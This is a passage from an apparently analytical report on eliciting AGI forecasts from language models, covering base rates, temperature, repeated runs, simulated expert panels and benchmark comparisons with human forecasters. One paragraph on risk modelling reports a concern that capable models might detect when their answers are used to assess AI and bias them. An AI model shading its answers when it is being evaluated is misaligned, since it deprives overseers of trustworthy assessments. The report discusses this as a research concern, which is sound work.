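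The argument against supplying a base rate is that the person writing the prompt may end up making the forecast. If the model follows Bayes' rule, raising the base rate from 1% to 9.2% multiplies the final odds by ten, more than most people would allow for any single piece of news about AI. If the model merely anchors on the number, the number biases the answer without adding information. The model may also count evidence twice. Davidson's figures exclude evidence from the abilities of current AI systems, but someone else's 1% might already include it, and the model can't distinguish the two.

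Including an unexplained base rate such as "1%" in the prompt seems worse than including no figure. A base rate is more useful if the prompt says where it comes from, what period it covers and what evidence it already includes. Even then, it makes sense to also ask the question without the base rate.

### A simple test

None of these experiments varied a base rate for AGI. Researchers could easily do so by running four versions of the 2024 prompt, with 0.1%, 1%, 10% and no figure, and making clear that any base rate covers the whole period to late 2030. Each version would need many runs to distinguish the effect of the base rate from chance variation.

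Jhang's slope then gives a convenient summary. With L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) for the log-odds,

slope = [L(answer at 10%) − L(answer at 0.1%)] / [L(10%) − L(0.1%)]

Suppose a model answers 12.25% when the base rate is 1%. If it applies Bayes' rule and gives the evidence the same weight each time, it should answer about 1.4% when the base rate is 0.1% and 61% when it is 10%. The log odds of its answers plotted against the log odds of the base rates would then have a slope of 1. If its answer is fixed in advance and it adjusts the arithmetic to match, it will answer about 12% each time, and the slope will be 0. Answers of 6% and 20% would give a slope of 0.29.

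An intermediate slope like that is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either anchoring or a sensible weight on a figure with no source. Researchers could distinguish the two by using another idea from Jhang and stating in some runs that the figure comes from a random-number generator. A sensible forecaster would ignore such a figure, so any slope that remained would be anchoring.

The version of the prompt with no figure shows what the model answers by default. If the sixteen models from 2024 had given a median of 30% without the 1% figure, the published 12.25% would mostly reflect one sentence at the end of the prompt.

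## Temperature, repeated runs and reasoning effort

A model's AGI forecast can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Some of this variation depends on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Researchers need to measure the variation by repeating the prompt before they can tell whether a new prompt has changed the forecast.

### What temperature does

The temperature T divides each candidate token's score f before the softmax turns the scores into chances:

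q_i = exp(f_i / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

Suppose a model is about to state its probability of AGI by 2030, and the candidate answers "5%", "10%" and "15%" have scores of 2, 3 and 1. The table shows how often the model would write each answer, in rounded figures.

| Temperature | "5%" | "10%" | "15%" | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 87% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 9.2% |
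| 2 | 31% | 51% | 19% | 9.4% |

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. The formula doesn't work at zero, so at that setting the software always picks the most likely candidate, here "10%". *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) states that temperature "can only flatten or sharpen" the model's existing probabilities, so no setting would make 15% this model's most likely answer.

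Randomness also enters through the reasoning that a model writes before the number. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for querying models repeatedly, points out that chance variation early in an answer affects the rest of it. One run might open with surveys that put AGI in the 2040s and another with a list of recent breakthroughs. The scores then differ when the model reaches the number, so the answers can vary much more than the table suggests. At temperature zero, the model follows just one line of reasoning, which may not lead to its most common answer at other temperatures.

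### Variation between runs is not uncertainty about AGI

Suppose a model answers 10% in all twenty runs, each time with a 90% interval of 2–30%. The interval is also generated text and may be a poor guide to how far off the estimate is. Neither the variation between runs nor the interval measures the real uncertainty about AGI, which comes from open questions such as whether current methods are enough. Temperature directly controls only the variation between runs. Setting it to zero can make a model repeat the same date, but doesn't make that date any less uncertain.

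Twenty runs of one model are not equivalent to a panel of twenty experts. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret language, and found that models gave very similar answers across runs at temperatures from 0 to 2. It describes the variation between runs as noise around "a single fixed judgment", whereas people differ in their interpretations.

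### Temperature zero does not make a forecast more accurate

Forecasting studies often use a temperature of zero. Schoenegger and colleagues did so to reduce variation in their comparison of prompts, and *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) did so for its main forecasts on 4,974 questions. This is a reasonable way to save money when there are many questions, because much of the noise in individual answers averages out. A study of AGI by 2030 has only one question, so the noise can't average out across questions.

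*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of temperature in forecasting. A small forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answered 296 questions about news events, such as where a court hearing would take place, ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature rose, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell steadily from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%. Within that range, lower temperatures made the model more consistent, but it was just as often wrong and just as overconfident.

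Very high temperatures do make answers worse. Above 1.6, the same model began to produce malformed answers and its accuracy fell to 33%. Some other models lose accuracy at lower temperatures. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen models on knowledge and reasoning. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10.

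Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that providers process many users' requests together and that some models send each token through only some of their components, both of which can change the result slightly. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely cancer trials were to run to completion, and repeated the question for 150 of the trials until each had six answers. For a typical trial, the answers had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points with every model, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperature zero. But in about a fifth of the repeated trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answers jumped between 0% and 100%.

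### Some current models do not offer the choice

Users can't change the temperature of several recent reasoning models. According to AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5*, users of that model must set the temperature to 1 or leave it unset. They can adjust the reasoning effort but can't switch reasoning off. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists the sampling settings as removed and gives five effort levels, from "low" to "max". Fezzi could not set a temperature for Claude Opus 5.5, ran GPT-5.5 on its defaults and suspected that DeepSeek ignored the temperature setting of zero. According to an error message that a user quotes in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, on OpenAI's forum, GPT-5 nano accepts only the default of 1.

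In 2024, Davide and colleagues chose a temperature of 1, which is now the only setting available on some models. A study that requires temperature zero would have to exclude those models.

No published study seems to have varied the temperature on an AGI question. *Value Leakage* asked an AGI question many times, always at a temperature of 1. The prompt quoted a tweet by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, that tagged an AI company at the end, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI through language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged their developer, Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower ones when the tweet tagged Google. The tag should not affect the answer, and one run per prompt would not have been enough to tell its effect from noise.

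### How many runs are enough?

The best figures on repeated runs come from Kauk, who asked 241 models a question about extinction and got a median answer of 10%. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation that isn't noise, was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five runs.

The second figure follows from the first by the formula given earlier for averages of graders, known as the Spearman–Brown formula. For five runs:

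5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 2.70 / 3.16 = 0.85

Solving the formula for k gives the number of runs needed to reach a target R:

k = R × (1 − 0.54) / (0.54 × (1 − R))

A target of 0.95 gives 16.2, so 17 runs.

| Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.95 |

Kauk's estimate of 0.54 has a margin of error of 0.08 in either direction. A reliability of 0.95 would take 23 runs if the true value were 0.46, and 12 if it were 0.62.

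These figures undermine rankings based on one run per model. Together with the spread of Kauk's results, they imply that a model's single answers have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points around its average. The difference between two models' single answers then has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points from noise alone, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. If AGI questions are similarly noisy, we can learn very little from the order of the thirteen models that answered between 3% and 15% in the 2024 study.

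Averaging the answers of sixteen models reduces noise of 4 points per answer to about 1 point, so a study that runs each model once can still estimate the group average fairly well. But it will understate how strongly the answers correlate with a model's size or age, for example. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.37 with single runs and 0.46 with an average of five runs per model.

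A reliability figure also depends on which cases the study compares. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variation was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. Those forecasts concerned thousands of different cases, so the figure doesn't mean the model was steadier than Kauk's.

If a provider reveals token probabilities, reading them directly can sometimes replace repeated runs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two methods on a question about choosing a brand of nappies. At a temperature of 1, they gave nearly the same average, but the sampled choices varied much more. Reading the probabilities directly is less suitable for AGI forecasts, because the token probabilities for the final number depend on the reasoning the model wrote before it, which can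 differ between runs.

### What averaging does for accuracy

Averaging several runs improves the expected Brier score by a predictable amount. For any question, whatever the outcome,

average Brier score of single runs = Brier score of their mean + variance between runs

If a model answers 0% half the time and 100% the other half, its single answers have an average Brier score of 0.5, while their mean, 50%, scores 0.25. The difference, 0.25, is the variance of the answers.

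In experiments on events other than AGI, combining repeated runs modestly improved accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that searches the web, gives a Brier score of 0.1182 for single forecasts on 498 questions, 0.1140 for the mean of ten and 0.1138 for the median. On a larger set of questions, most of the improvement came within the first five runs. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), taking the median of five runs improved one model's score from 0.1655 to 0.1610.

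Yuan and colleagues found a larger gain, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, when they averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search. Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. The squared error on pairs of opposite questions fell by 76%, so the two probabilities in a pair typically summed to about 11 points away from 100%, down from 22. Averaging ten runs should remove 90% of purely random squared error, so most of the incoherence was probably noise, but some would remain however many runs were averaged.

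Averaging repeated runs would make AGI forecasts only slightly more accurate. With a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, it can't improve the expected Brier score by more than the variance, which is 0.04² = 0.0016. The better reason to average is that the next person who does the same will get roughly the same answer.

Averaging repeated runs does not remove errors that all the runs share. If a base rate of 1% in the prompt lowers every answer, averaging seventeen runs only gives a more precise estimate of the lowered answer. Adding different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Combining all seven improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047.

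### Does more reasoning change the forecast?

Reasoning effort hardly changed the models' estimates on the extinction question. Kauk could compare at least two levels of effort in 168 models. Relative to medium effort, the odds the models gave were 1.05 times as high with no reasoning and 1.07 times as high at maximum effort. Either difference would move an estimate of 10% by about half a percentage point, and both could be due to chance.

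The stated intervals changed more. The upper bound of the 90% interval was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning than at medium effort, and 2.7 points higher at maximum effort. Longer reasoning may have covered more ways for things to go badly, or it may simply contain more talk of uncertainty. Kauk's data can't show whether the wider intervals are better.

Another experiment suggests why the estimates might barely move. Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger forecasting model to answer news questions immediately, then let it reason freely before answering. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions, and the stated confidence was very similar. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. The model's answer seems to have been largely determined before it wrote out any reasoning.

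That model was small and specialized, and its prompts often included news articles. Reasoning might help more with an AGI forecast, which involves extrapolating trends and interpreting definitions. Testing this would require asking the AGI question at several effort levels.

### A procedure for repeated runs

Anyone who wants a usable AGI forecast from a model could proceed as follows.

1. **Ask at least ten times.** Each run should be a new conversation with exactly the same prompt, including today's date. Ranking models with similar answers takes seventeen runs or more. For a group average, adding models is usually a better use of money than adding runs.
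2. **Leave the temperature at its default.** This keeps the procedure the same for models that don't allow changes. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings from models, offers repeated runs at the default as an alternative to temperature zero.
3. **Report the median.** If nine runs say 10% and one says 100%, the mean is 19% and the median is still 10%. The median also copes with dates, where one answer of "never" makes a mean impossible to calculate.
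4. **Report the spread between runs, and keep it separate from the models' stated intervals.** The range that contains the middle 80% of answers is easy to understand. If the answers form two clusters, as DeepSeek's sometimes did, it is better to show them all, because no single figure describes them.
5. **Record the settings.** These include the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the reasoning effort, any web search, the limit on the answer's length and the number of failed runs. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash under the old name, and its forecasts were noticeably better than those from an earlier round. Without a record of the version, a change of model could look like a change of mind about AGI.

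## How the models' answers compare with human forecasts

Human forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, so a model's date can be close to one group's forecast and far from another's. This limits how well human forecasts can be used to check a model's answer.

### Four human forecasts

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2047. Most groups of invited researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a bias shared by the whole field. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

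The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

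The institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also answered 80%, with a slightly earlier date of 2047.

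The Metaculus median for general AI was much earlier, at November 2030 as of July 2026.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. For most of 2026, its main milestone was the "automated coder", which an AI company has reached when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

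In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set out a simple way to reach such a date. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were that u was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. The time remaining is then

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

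which gives May 2028. The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year. The group's forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The group moved its dates much earlier in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

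Their main reason was an estimate by METR that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new dates depend on a rather uncertain estimate.

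| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including a hard Turing test and a model car | 50% by November 2030 |
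| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what each forecast covers. HLMI includes all physical work, which should make its date later. The institute's panel might take years to agree that AGI exists, even after a qualifying system is on sale. The AI Futures Project leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which should make its dates earlier.

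But other differences in definition should have the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project's date is about two decades earlier than the institute's, even though its system has to beat top experts and the institute's only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional. Metaculus's date is also earlier than the institute's, even though its definition requires some physical work and the institute's requires none. Much of the gap must therefore reflect disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

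### Finding the nearest human forecast

In the fifty-model poll on the AI Roundtable, which used a definition of AGI close to that of Metaculus, the median answer was 2040. The Metaculus forecast was August 2033 that spring, according to the model that looked it up, and November 2030 by July. The models' median was therefore roughly six to nine years later than the human forecast on the most similar question. The newest Grok and Gemini models were much closer, with answers between 2031.5 and 2035.

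The institute's panel is a better match for the sixteen models from 2024, because their prompt defined AGI by intellectual tasks. The median expert's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%), or about 7% by the end of 2030 if the chance is the same every year. The models' median was 12.25%, but they answered two years earlier, from a prompt with its own base rate and criteria. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore only weak evidence that the models and the experts agree.

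Only Kauk asked models a question with the same wording as one people had already answered. The question was about extinction, and the median model's answer was twice the median researcher's.

The human dates are so spread out that a model's date is likely to be close to at least one of them. The four groups' dates are roughly 2028, 2030, 2047 and 2050. If a model agrees with a group when their dates are within five years of each other, then 24 of the 30 years from 2026 to 2055 agree with at least one group. A model that picked one of those years at random would therefore have an 80% chance of agreeing with a group of human forecasters.

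By Bayes' rule, such a match is weak evidence that a model is a good forecaster. Even if a good forecaster were certain to match some group, the likelihood ratio relative to a random guesser would be 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Someone who started at 50% on whether a model was a good forecaster rather than a random guesser would end up at about 56%. The fifty models' median of 2040 falls in the only gap between the groups, from 2036 to 2041. The newer models' dates are near the Metaculus forecast and the older models' dates are near the two expert surveys, so a reader could use the poll to support either.

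A match would be stronger evidence if researchers had chosen the comparison group in advance, on the basis of its definition.

### Human forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow

Agreement with human forecasts would also mean more if the forecasters had a good record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the following 18 months or so. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

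The table gives some of the forecasts that Todd checked, including Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
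| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

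The last of these is the most extreme. The median forecast in that survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences was off by 28 years. Todd had done little better, having given a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027.

These misses are not independent. Progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who did the same would have predicted too little progress on several tests at once, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to five. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so the bias seems to concern what AI can do and may not extend to how quickly it changes the economy.

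People who follow AI closely made similar mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The longest task length estimated for any model at that point was about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was soon estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra made that judgement ten months before the deadline, using an estimate with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is weaker evidence than the settled forecasts in the table.

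The evidence that people with the earliest AGI dates are right is weak. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups forecast 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what those scores will lead to.

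Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters also now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. A model trained on older text could therefore have learned that superforecasters are more cautious than experts, which is out of date on these questions.

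A model that repeats past human forecasts would inherit their errors and miss later revisions. Suppose a model's training data ends in late October 2025, when the Metaculus forecast for general AI was June 2033. If the model gives that date in July 2026, its answer is more than two and a half years later than the forecasters' own date by then. If the forecasters' date is still too late, the model's is even further off. Moving every model's date a few years earlier would be a crude fix, though, since forecasters who have noticed their mistake may already have corrected for it, or overcorrected.

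### Panels of simulated experts

A more elaborate approach is to have models play a panel of experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried this in *Scalable Delphi* with estimates of cybersecurity risk and sea-level rise. They did not ask about AGI, but as with AGI, nobody can look up the right answers to their questions.

The Delphi method began at RAND in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and independently writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers, repeating the process until they converge. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

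Lorenz and Fritz gave all these roles to language models. For the cybersecurity questions, the five panelists had personas such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. They answered, read a summary that a model had written, and answered again. In one study, the GPT-5.1 panel finished in 11 minutes and cost $11.

The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers, such as what an AI agent had scored on a set of hacking tasks, given other agents' scores. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Hiding the names of the agents and tests removed most of the models' ability to tell strong agents from weak ones. The panelists' ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the test.

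Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that human experts had already completed.

**Malware.** Murray and colleagues (2025) asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from a language model. They asked five versions of the question, each with a model that could solve harder tasks than the last. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel was closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was.

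Barrett and colleagues (2025) had asked for ten quantities describing how AI might help ransomware gangs. The simulated panels were close to the human medians on probabilities but not on open-ended counts. For example, from a baseline of 10 attackers, humans gave a median estimate of 30 with the most capable AI, while GPT-5.1's panel gave 27 and Claude's gave 175. Both panels' written reasons included much the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they don't explain why Claude's number was more than six times GPT-5.1's.

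This study also shows how a Delphi panel can converge on a misreading of the question. The briefing gave a typical ransom of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts estimated the size of a ransom when a victim pays, but four of the five panelists in each of the two simulated panels multiplied the figures and started from about $165,000. Claude's fifth panelist read the question as the humans did, but after seeing the panel's summary it described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Clearer wording fixed the problem in both panels. Without the human answers for comparison, readers could have mistaken the agreement within Claude's panel for a sign of accuracy.

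**Sea level.** Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres, while both simulated panels gave about 65. For 2300 under high warming, the median of GPT-5.1's panel was still about half the human median. The median of Claude's panel was much closer to the human one and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's.

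Lorenz and Fritz conclude that simulated panels' forecasts stay close to human forecasts near known baselines and diverge from them on far extrapolations. The sea-level results support the claim about far extrapolations better than the claim about known baselines, since the panels' figure for the nearest date was already half the human one. It is also surprising that the models didn't reproduce the results of the study by Bamber and colleagues, which was published years before the models' training cutoffs and may well have been in their training data.

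Lorenz and Fritz then gave post-2018 measurements to GPT-5.1's panel. These showed that the ice sheets had added almost nothing beyond the earlier trend, and the panel's medians fell by 11–28%. Lowering the estimates makes sense, but a few years of data reduced the high-warming median for 2300 from 1,178 to 941 millimetres, and the researchers do not defend the size of that change. AGI dates might be just as sensitive to a few recent headlines in the prompt.

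Predicting a date for AGI means extrapolating far ahead with no measured baseline, so these results give little reason to expect a simulated panel to match human experts on this question. Where it did match them, the experts could still be wrong.

### Changing the persona or changing the model

The ransomware study also found that a simulated panel's answers varied more between models than between personas. In the first round, different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists had read the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

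Personas add some variety, but most of it disappears once the panelists see each other's answers. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. Someone who wants a range of AGI forecasts would do better to ask several developers' models than to have one model play an economist, a roboticist and a sceptic. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

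### What risk modellers think of simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. They discussed misuse and loss of control, not the date of AGI, but faced the same choice between asking subject experts, asking skilled forecasters and simulating experts with a language model. Murray and Papadatos, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the malware study with human participants that Lorenz and Fritz repeated.

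Some participants were wary of simulated experts because the method is new and has little evidence supporting it. There was also a strong desire to test it. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough, and bringing them together is slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues call the early results promising, but point out that human expert groups disagree so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

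They also worry about circularity, since the model estimating the risks is built in the same way as the systems it is assessing. A model's estimates depend on its training data and how its developer refined it, so a developer could influence them, deliberately or not. More capable models might also detect that someone is using their answers to assess AI and bias them as a result. The same concern applies to AGI forecasts, where a model predicts the progress of its own successors and competitors.

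Policymakers may be reluctant to trust simulated panels, even ones that forecast as well as people, because models lack the institutional standing of human experts. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour combining model estimates with human oversight, and using simulated experts within a structured process such as Delphi.

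## How accurate models are on questions that have been settled

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2030 yet, but researchers have scored models on thousands of settled questions about elections, share prices, armed conflicts and other subjects. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Results from 2025 and earlier, when the best humans were usually well ahead, are now mainly of historical interest.

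Scores mean little without a comparison. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. The main tests therefore compare models with people on the same or similar questions.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that continually adds new questions. Some are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling templates with figures from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Participants answer before anyone knows the outcome.

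In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year, mostly because models had overtaken it. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017, or about a year of model progress, and projected that models would catch up in November.

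Models seem to have matched superforecasters by July, when systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

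The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the newest models have answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. As of August 2026, the superforecasters' record on market questions also covered only 57 resolved questions, which counted as much towards their overall score as 521 dataset questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

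Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that language models forecast as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the US Federal Reserve in response to prominent news, and they were right.

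A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a group of superforecasters is unfair. Taking a median removes individual mistakes, so a typical superforecaster would do worse than the group. This matters less for the newest systems, many of which also combine several forecasts.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares people and programs on identical questions. Its tournaments pit "bots", programs that forecast with one or more language models, against professionals chosen for their record on the site. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

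score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and p is the professionals' probability. If the bots said 50%, the professionals said 60% and the event happened, the bots would score −18. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far. The table's last column converts them into a rough comparison of the probabilities.

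| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals have won every season, but their last two winning margins could easily be due to chance. In summer 2026, two equally good teams would have differed by at least that much about 94% of the time.

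These tournaments are designed with unusual care. In spring 2026, Metaculus first ranked 173 bots on 198 questions that the professionals didn't see, then compared the ten best bots with ten professionals on 99 other questions. Because the second set of questions was different, luck in the first stage would not carry over. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, the margin was often larger, so the average scores were close.

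Individual professionals still have an edge. When Wilson ranked everyone separately for the summer season, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, which is open to ordinary users of the site. A simple bot that Metaculus runs itself came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. By 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, and one called laertes was in first place, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. (He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring cup.)

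### The AIA Forecaster

One of the first credible claims that AI had matched superforecasters came in November 2025 from the investment firm Bridgewater. The technical report on its system, *AIA Forecaster*, gives these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | 498 ForecastBench questions | The 76 market questions among them | 1,610 questions from busy markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
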